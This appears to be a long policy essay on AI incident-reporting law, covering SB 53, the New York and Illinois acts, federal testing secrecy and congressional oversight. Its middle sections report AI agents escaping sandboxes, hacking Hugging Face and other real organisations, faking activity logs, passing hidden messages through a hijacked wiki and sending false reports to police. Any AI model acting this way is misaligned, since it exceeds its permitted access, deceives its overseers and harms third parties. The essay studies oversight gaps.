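There is a reasonable case for a narrower trigger. The first RAISE Act listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model", and users get around models' safeguards all the time. Even though an incident had to show increased risk, a cautious developer might have reported so many minor cases that the state, like the investigators who read banks' reports, could not pick out the serious ones. But requiring an injury excludes the near misses that nuclear plants and pilots report every day. The wording on deception is no clearer, because the developer has to judge whether an event that hurt nobody shows materially increased risk of a disaster.

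The maximum penalty in SB 53 also fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Some changes strengthened the laws. SB 53's casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 people to more than 50. New York's amended act added the internal-use summaries and extended incident reporting to frontier developers that had spent less than $100 million on computing. But the July version of SB 53 would have made companies publish their assessments of internal use, while the final law only requires them to send the state confidential summaries.

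### The missing federal duty

The United States briefly had a national rule requiring AI developers to report their models' capabilities. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to require information from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Whether or not anything had gone wrong, these companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

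In January 2024 the White House said the Commerce Department was using these powers to obtain safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could end the duty without Congress because it rested on an executive order. The administration's 2026 arrangement for testing models before release is officially voluntary.

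Later state laws don't replace what the federal government lost. Under the 2023 order, a worrying test result was itself reportable. California's nearest equivalent is a quarterly summary of internal risk, which goes to an emergency office with much less access than the federal government to classified information about weapons and foreign threats.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from acting. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Government Technology reported that states that don't comply risk losing federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a lawsuit might succeed, and the threat to funding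 could discourage other states from acting.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies shouldn't have to follow a different law in each state. The argument is stronger against Illinois's audits than against incident-reporting rules, which are nearly the same in all three states. It would also be more persuasive if there were a national rule to replace the state laws. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald.

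All three states' laws already let them accept compliance with federal incident-reporting requirements in place of their own, if the federal requirements are at least as strict. New York would still require companies to send it copies of their federal reports at the same time, and Illinois would accept only a federal system that also included outside audits. California doesn't require copies, so its Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving reports from companies that chose the federal route. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the Office to withdraw its approval if the federal rules no longer qualify. Until it did, a company might be able to argue that it didn't have to report to anyone.

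## What happened when AI incidents first tested these laws?

California's SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company's systems during an internal test. State officials decided that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The public still learned a good deal about this breach and similar incidents at other developers, mostly from the companies, one of the victims, outside researchers and journalists.

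### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and an earlier dispute under the law concerned that duty rather than an incident. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first model at that level. For such models, the framework calls for extra safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

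According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests suggested that this model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

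Presidents' lawyers argued about "hostilities" in much the same way, but they were interpreting a word Congress had chosen, while OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written itself. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and does not appear to have announced a finding on the complaint since.

### From the first warning signs to disclosure

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent (a model carrying out a task by itself) had reached the internet without permission and was exchanging messages with other agents. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders handling it did not know how much the agents had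 been communicating. They had the service repaired, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

Within days, agents had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and on 16 July announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day the company linked the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". The main model was a research prototype, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public on 9 July, was also involved.

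OpenAI and California disagree about how the company learned of the incident. OpenAI says its own monitoring led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. California later alleged that OpenAI had claimed to learn of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference matters for any law that sets a reporting deadline based on when a company discovers an incident.

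Anthropic began checking its tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest was in April. Anthropic found all three by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

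Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a test environment run by an outside partner was connected by mistake. In the most serious case, a model obtained several hundred rows of data from a real company's database and continued even after identifying the company as real.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported an incident from its own testing. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real company during a safety test. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

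### Did SB 53 cover the Hugging Face breach?

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer.

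Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. Nobody has suggested that the breach caused any of these, which leaves only the fourth kind, deception of the developer. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the breach against each condition for that kind in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that it might meet some conditions but probably not all.

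One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents did get around restrictions and try to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might just have used every means available to solve the task, and in July nobody had said whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Outside investigators partly answered that question on 26 August. They found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could still argue about what a model intends, but faking a log looks a lot like deceiving whoever relies on it.

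The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion doesn't seem to cover OpenAI's test, which, as Arnold and Llerena point out, measured hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore seems to read SB 53 too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. The exclusion would be even harder to apply to the agents' misbehaviour in May and June, which happened during training.

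Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the breach hurt nobody and did limited financial damage, far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk of catastrophe a little, so a greater ability to hack does not obviously count as a material increase.

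There is a reasonable contrary argument. The breach involved two kinds of conduct that count towards catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and a model evading its developer's control. Only the scale of the harm fell short, and the deception category requires just a greater risk of harm on that scale. OpenAI wrote in July that the breach implied that abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings", and in August it called the breach a "warning shot". A company that learns this about its models should raise its estimate of the risk, although people can disagree about whether the increase is material.

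Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but it isn't the only reasonable reading, and Snow stated it 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports. Arnold and Llerena see the law's design as circular, because nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk without the detailed information that reports are supposed to provide.

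The same reading would probably exempt Anthropic's incidents. According to Anthropic, its models believed, at least at first, that they were in a simulation, and none deliberately tried to escape. There is therefore less reason to say they deceived anyone.

### What a report would have added

Even if the breach had been reportable, the due date would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" it. The table shows when the report would have been due for each of three possible discovery dates under California's law and under the New York and Illinois laws, which are not yet in force.

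| Possible date of discovery | Due under California's 15 days | Due under 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet | About 10 June | About 29 May |
| 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

Only a report based on the May or early July events could have reached officials before the breach, and those events were even less likely to count as critical safety incidents. If the reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI's public statement came two weeks before California's deadline.

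OpenAI's statement also contained far more than the four short items the law requires in a report. Arnold and Llerena listed questions that a legally required report could leave unanswered, including how hard it had been for the agents to get out, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI's August report answered the last question by describing the warning signs from May.

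Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the breach. He has a good case, because SB 1047 listed more kinds of incident and did not require deception. But the bill also required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about how much the risk had risen. SB 1047 also required outside audits, which might have made more difference because auditors would have had a reason to visit before anything went wrong.

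### The limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI invited two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study its models' behaviour, and they published their report on the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered where agents were leaving messages, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. An office that received a "short and plain statement" would probably never have learned this.

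OpenAI let the investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May. At its request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the report but said it hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

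The investigators had agreed not to examine who had seen the warning signs or what they did about them, which a regulator would need to know to decide whether OpenAI should have acted in May. There are legitimate reasons to limit an outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research specialise in how models behave, and OpenAI was also working with the security company CrowdStrike. A company facing lawsuits also has reason to be careful about what outsiders write.

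### The German wiki

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after Reuters reported on it. Reuters also found that the company's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything publicly.

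OpenAI classified the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model acted in ways its developer did not intend. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026) reports the company's view that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. That is true of misalignment in general, but OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Describing the takeover as misalignment leaves it unclear whether that deadline, or any other in the Code, applied.

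On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI told the Commission while it was keeping the matter from the public, or only after the researchers and Reuters had exposed it. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has shown that the takeover involved theft or caused measurable harm, so OpenAI may have reported more than it had to.

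The Next Web also pointed out that the AI Act's reporting duties apply mainly to models on the EU market. They might therefore not cover the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was never released. That argument would be weaker than it looks, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also took part. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the wiki agents also ran on an unreleased model.

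Still, the Commission has a report, and it can follow up by demanding documents and imposing fines. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

### California turns to subpoenas and a lawsuit

Other officials sought the information that the notification duty had not delivered. On 3 August, 15 states led by Iowa demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena three weeks later. By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and he also served a subpoena at the end of that month.

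On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

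The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responded that it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026).

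Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, and the complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. That fits the state's view that the breach was not reportable, though unfair competition cases in California can rely on violations of other laws. If the figure of 80 is right, the state learned about a long list of OpenAI incidents only by investigating. OpenAI may not have had to report any of them unless one killed or injured someone.

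More incidents became public in the autumn. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a separate suit by several nonprofits, cites press reports that OpenAI's agents had gained access to an Australian government health database and that a model made by Anthropic had sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

### Did the laws fail, or did voluntary disclosure work?

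One argument that the laws failed is that hundreds of AI agents attacked a company without human direction, and SB 53, the first US state law written for such models, did not require a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Reports under the law are confidential and the first totals are not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot check whether companies are complying.

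The governor's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. The law's defenders can also say that it worked as written, since legislators deliberately limited most of the reporting trigger to cases of serious harm. But this argument supports the officials who applied the law more than the law itself, because a state that requires reports only of disasters will learn little from them that it would not learn from the news.

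However, OpenAI named itself within a day of making the connection, and its announcement led Anthropic to look for similar problems. Anthropic's decision to disclose is the best evidence for voluntary disclosure, because the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing and Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, at least for a while. In its announcement, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing and urged other developers to run similar reviews.

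OpenAI's own record is more mixed. It announced its role in the Hugging Face breach after the victim had published an account and while investigators on both sides were tracing the attack. When its agents took over a neglected wiki, no victim was watching, and the company said nothing publicly until outsiders did. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the earlier comparison of costs would predict this difference, because OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach was much more likely to come out anyway.

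Disclosure may also have been easier for Anthropic than it would have been a month earlier. After OpenAI's announcement, a smaller incident was less shocking, and a company that came forward could present itself as responsible. Anthropic stressed the differences, saying its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. None of this makes its disclosure less useful to the public, but it suggests that disclosing is easier for the second company than for the first.

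Arnold and Llerena see a longer-term weakness in relying on voluntary disclosure, because a company that offers information attracts more scrutiny than one that doesn't. OpenAI's disclosures led to subpoenas and a lawsuit against it. In late July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, xAI and several other developers had revealed no similar events, which did not mean none had happened. A company watching OpenAI's experience might reasonably decide to say less next time. OpenAI seems to see the problem, since it asked California in August to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

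The public learned much more in 2026 from voluntary disclosure than from the notification duties. But that disclosure began with a victim that caught the intruders, and the companies largely decided what to leave out.

### Which kinds of erosion appeared

SB 53 is too new to have eroded much, and its trigger was narrow from the start. The California office that should receive the reports also read the trigger narrowly, announcing that no report was due. By contrast, when presidents' lawyers stretched the meaning of "hostilities," some members of Congress objected. The office's reading may be an honest one of a restrictive text, but a developer that wants to stay silent about a similar event can now cite it.

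There are only weak signs of relabelling. Classifying the wiki takeover as misalignment moved it away from the categories that have deadlines, but OpenAI still sent the Commission a report. The Commission would not give the filing date, so it is unclear whether OpenAI stretched the deadline.

The alleged answers to California's subpoenas are the clearest example of thin content, if the complaint describes them fairly. They were responses to an investigation, not notifications, but the effect on the recipient was similar. The terms of the METR and Redwood Research study also made its content thinner, but the investigators disclosed those terms, so readers could see what was missing.

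Flooding did not appear. Officials complained of too little information, and nobody suggested that developers were burying them in trivial reports.

The most serious problem was a failure to look for incidents, though nobody has shown that it was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. Its three July incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A developer that checked a random 1% of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to check about 11% for an even chance. Without a fuller review, an incident from January could remain unknown until August, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not start until then.

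The statement of 10 August could still become a precedent. New York and Illinois will use the same definition of a critical safety incident from January 2027, and a developer there could cite California's decision about Hugging Face after a less serious incident. New York's new office wouldn't have to accept that reading, because it can add its own reporting requirements. In California, a different reading would require the Office of Emergency Services to change its position or the legislature to change the law.

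## Would governments report what they learn about dangerous AI?

The US government now tests some frontier models before their public release, so companies are no longer the only ones who know what unreleased models can do. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI systems in secret. An official who learns that a model has a dangerous capability is in much the same position as a chemical maker with a worrying animal study, except that the official can also classify the result. No federal law specifically requires the executive branch to tell Congress about such a finding.

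### What officials learn, and from whom

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, has testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center used to publish reviews of the models it tested. In June 2026, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told it to stop publishing them while the administration implemented a new executive order.

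President Trump signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government may share test results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't mention Congress, and it states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

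Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it forced Anthropic to withdraw both models for everyone until 1 July. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the department acted without formal testing or an agreed threshold, apparently because Amazon had reported a way around a model's safeguards. If so, the government learned of the danger from another company rather than from its own tests.

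The legal basis was also weak. An essay in the Harvard Law Review pointed out that export rules don't treat potential access to information as a release, and a model's future answers don't exist yet. A category covering model weights might have fitted better, but in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created one.

People could discover this action without a notification duty because two well-known products disappeared. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. A similar request about a model that nobody outside the company had heard of could stay secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing in all but name, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may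 have been legitimate.

### The framework nobody may read

The administration finished the framework around 1 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that it had no process for companies to disclose real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, like the one that had just happened at Hugging Face. Even the companies involved were working largely from memory.

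An official told reporters in August that the framework was unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides agreed in September on a narrower list of records, but the government then refused to release any, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

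Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the refusal, dated 30 October. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. One was the seven-page framework, and another was a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 were messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

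The government gave several reasons. It said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that it had drawn up the lists of partners from developers' confidential customer lists, and that some of the records contained legal advice or internal deliberations. Some of this is persuasive. A public list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal the model, and developers might stop sharing customer lists if the government published them. There is also a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass or fail.

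These reasons don't apply equally to all 60 pages. The rules for deciding which models the government reviews are not a customer list. The national security exemption covers only classified material, and an official called the framework unclassified in August, though officials may have classified some or all of it since then. More importantly, a reason to withhold a document from the public is not necessarily a reason to withhold it from Congress. The Freedom of Information Act is, in its own words, "not authority to withhold information from Congress", and the intelligence committees already hold secrets at least as sensitive as a seven-page testing policy.

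### What Congress must be told

Members of Congress have had to ask the administration about its oversight of AI models. On 4 August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about how it judged a model's risk (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and so a member of the Gang of Eight. The letter urged the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A day later, Jim Banks, a Republican senator, wrote to the treasury secretary about federal oversight of unreleased models (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

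In September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, sought a classified briefing for all senators on how the government was testing models (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). Democrats were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Some members may have had private briefings, but the letters suggest that any briefings left basic questions open.

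The administration could ignore most of these requests without breaking a law. The Justice Department advised in 2017 that individual members of Congress, including the senior minority members of committees, have no authority to demand information unless their chamber or committee grants it. Republicans controlled both chambers, so Democrats could not issue subpoenas. The minority gained a power over nonbinding international agreements in 2022, but no law gives it a similar power over the testing framework.

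Several existing duties come close to covering AI, but each leaves a gap.

| Duty | What Congress should learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Defence authorization laws on autonomous weapons | Changes to the Pentagon's policy, approvals of lethal autonomous weapons, and waivers of its review | Systems that recommend targets to a person, who then decides whether to fire |
| Notice of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours | That the operation took place | Whether a model planned or ran it |
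| Duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" | Significant intelligence activities and failures | Tests of a company's model, if officials decide that these are not intelligence work |
| Yearly report under the export control law | How the Commerce Department has used its powers | Evidence behind a particular action, until long afterwards |

The reports on autonomous weapons are the most specific. The Pentagon's policy requires senior officials to review certain weapons that can select and attack targets without further human involvement, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Congress has required the department to report approvals and waivers, which makes it harder to waive a review quietly. But the department still decides which weapons need review, and its policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment"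 over the use of force without defining "appropriate". If officials decide that a soldier who approves a machine's recommendations is exercising enough judgment, the weapon may never be reviewed or reported to Congress.

Intelligence agencies may soon have more to report. In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee sent the full Senate a bill whose eleven sections on AI include a review of how agencies use AI to support targeting, reports on "novel uses" of AI, and labels on AI outputs in targeting work (U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)). The bill would also repeal some existing report and briefing requirements. Agencies would presumably have some influence over what counts as novel, and a use stops being novel once it is routine, even if it has become more dangerous.

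President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security required agencies to list their "high impact" systems every year. But it did not provide for publishing the lists, and any later president could withdraw it.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes the fullest argument for new duties in this area. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), she argues that two kinds of obscurity reinforce each other. Ordinary national security secrecy leaves Congress dependent on what the executive tells it. AI is also opaque, because the people who use a model, and often those who built it, can't see exactly why it produced a particular answer.

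Government secrecy and the opacity of AI each make the other harder to overcome. Deeks gives the example of government lawyers who must check whether an operation is legal but may be unable to trace the data used to train a targeting model, particularly if a contractor trained it. In *Losing public law values*, an extract from her book published by the Miller Center, she imagines the lawyers who reviewed the raid on Osama bin Laden also having to judge the AI tools that had found him. If lawyers can't be sure, their assurances to Congress mean less. Congress may not know that an intelligence report relied on AI, or that a model contributed to a strike that killed civilians, so it doesn't know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also expects Congress to be reluctant to act, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

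In its most alarming example, Just Security's *The Double Black Box* warns that American and foreign cyber tools could attack each other and escalate into an armed conflict without any person deciding to start one. But the War Powers Resolution assumes that a president knows when he has sent forces into hostilities.

How much the second box adds is debatable, because human analysts can't fully explain their judgments either, and Congress rarely gets to question them. A model is easier to check in one respect, since a tester can give it the same case a thousand times and count the errors, which nobody can do with an analyst. But this helps overseers only if they can run the tests or trust the people who did. They therefore have a reason to ask for test results as well as a description of how an agency uses a model.

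*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports from a lecture that Deeks proposes a framework law modelled on the covert action statute. The president would have to sign off on high-risk uses of AI in national security, and the executive would report these uses to Congress. Certain decisions would also require notice, like the 48-hour letters under the War Powers Resolution. She would ban AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons and create a joint committee on AI with permanent staff. If Congress can't agree on a full framework, she thinks it should at least require reports.

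### Would this repeat the failures of covert action notice?

The covert action law requires a written finding, which makes it difficult for a president to deny responsibility. That matters when an agency might otherwise blame an algorithm. But copying the law as it stands would also let presidents tell almost nobody. They could limit notice to the Gang of Eight, and they might use the exemption for "traditional military activities" to leave out much of what the armed forces do with AI. Deeks's joint committee could be a better recipient, as long as the law guarantees it the notices instead of letting the president choose who sees them.

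A notice about AI would be harder to understand than the one Rockefeller received about the surveillance programme, which he couldn't discuss with a technician. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) supports more reporting but asks what Congress would receive. It could be training data, a list of systems, or simulations of how they behave, and Patel doubts that members and their staff have the expertise to judge any of these. The best answer in Deeks's plan is a permanent expert staff. An earlier Just Security article about AI in the intelligence agencies suggests that more detail would not be enough. It describes committees that ask for still more detail when they understand a programme poorly, and so learn a lot about individual steps but little about whether the programme is working.

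Patel's other objection is more serious. Notice of a covert action works because there is a particular operation to approve and report. An AI system that helps battlefield commanders may run continuously. If a system recommends 200 targets a day, reporting each one would mean 73,000 notices to Congress a year. A single notice when the system first enters service would be manageable, but it would not cover a later software update that doubled the system's error rate, or a new order that gave soldiers ten seconds to check a recommendation instead of ten minutes. The law would have to specify which changes require a new notice, and officials would have a reason to describe each change as minor.

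An officer may also be unaware that a model caused a mistake, a problem that covert action never had to the same extent. The officials who hid the sale of missiles to Iran knew exactly what they were hiding. Without a duty to investigate as well as to report, the military could comply fully and still tell Congress very little.

Members of Congress who have been briefed on a covert programme have a chance to end it each year, when Congress refills the CIA's contingency fund. AI is harder to cut off this way because it is often one component of a larger system. Congress can't easily refuse to pay for the software that scans drone footage without affecting the drones. The Just Security article, which was written to speed up the agencies' adoption of AI, recommended looser measures of progress and admitted that the committees might lose some certainty over spending, their strongest means of control.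 Deeks also looks for checks outside Congress, including technology companies and foreign allies, which sometimes see what Congress cannot. Patel doubts that companies eager to sell AI to the government will restrain it. Still, OpenAI told the public about the government's request in June.

### Britain, the EU and other governments

The UK's AI Security Institute is somewhat more open than its American counterpart has become. It has published results for some models, including tests it ran jointly with the Americans in 2024, but it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare for them. It was founded without a statute and relies on developers' cooperation, so it has no power to demand a model and no specific legal duty to tell Parliament what it finds.

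The EU has written more of its system into law. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, whereas the American government has not said which models its framework covers. But the reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office are mostly confidential.

Governments could also benefit from each other's warnings, as Sweden would have from a Soviet warning before Chernobyl's radiation reached Forsmark. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the American framework. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. No treaty requires a government that discovers a dangerous capability in a model to warn other governments. In August, Britain's institute voluntarily disclosed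 an incident from its own testing.

Some members of Congress have started to look for other sources of information. On 19 November, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety. They plan to have developers, independent experts and officials brief them after security incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). A caucus can't issue subpoenas, so these briefings will be voluntary too.

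## How would AI reporting behave under heavy pressure?

The incidents of 2026 came to light after models had already broken into other people's systems. The reporting laws have not yet been tested in a harder situation, where a developer privately finds a danger that has hurt nobody just as a competitor prepares to launch. A hypothetical case shows what the existing duties would require then.

### Six weeks to launch

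Suppose it is early 2027, and the New York and Illinois laws are in force. A large developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and published a safety framework, as California requires. On day 1, an internal test shows that its unreleased model can find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and write working attacks without human help. That crosses the company's own threshold for dangerous hacking ability. A rival will release a comparable model on day 22, and the developer plans to release its own on day 36. The model has not harmed or deceived anyone.

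None of the three state laws requires an incident report on day 1, because a test result isn't a critical safety incident. Yet California legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, that timely incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge".

The developer must follow its own framework, which calls for stronger safeguards once a model crosses the threshold, but the developer decides whether that has happened. It can call the result preliminary and repeat the test, as a careful scientist also would. If the repeat tests took 25 days, the framework's safeguards might not apply until day 26, after the rival's launch. Meanwhile, the developer can lawfully keep quiet. If a journalist asked whether the new model was dangerous, SB 53 would forbid a materially misleading answer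 but allow "no comment".

The developer could also change the threshold. SB 53 lets a large developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the developer made the change on day 8, it could wait until day 38 to publish it, two days after the launch. The EU would find out sooner, by about day 15, because the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of a revised framework, with a log of what changed and why, within five business days of confirming it. If the developer left the framework alone, it would owe the AI Office no such notice.

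The Code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. The AI Office might therefore be expecting a result like this one. But the estimate can be a wide range of dates, and the Code sets no deadline for companies to tell the Office that they have such a model.

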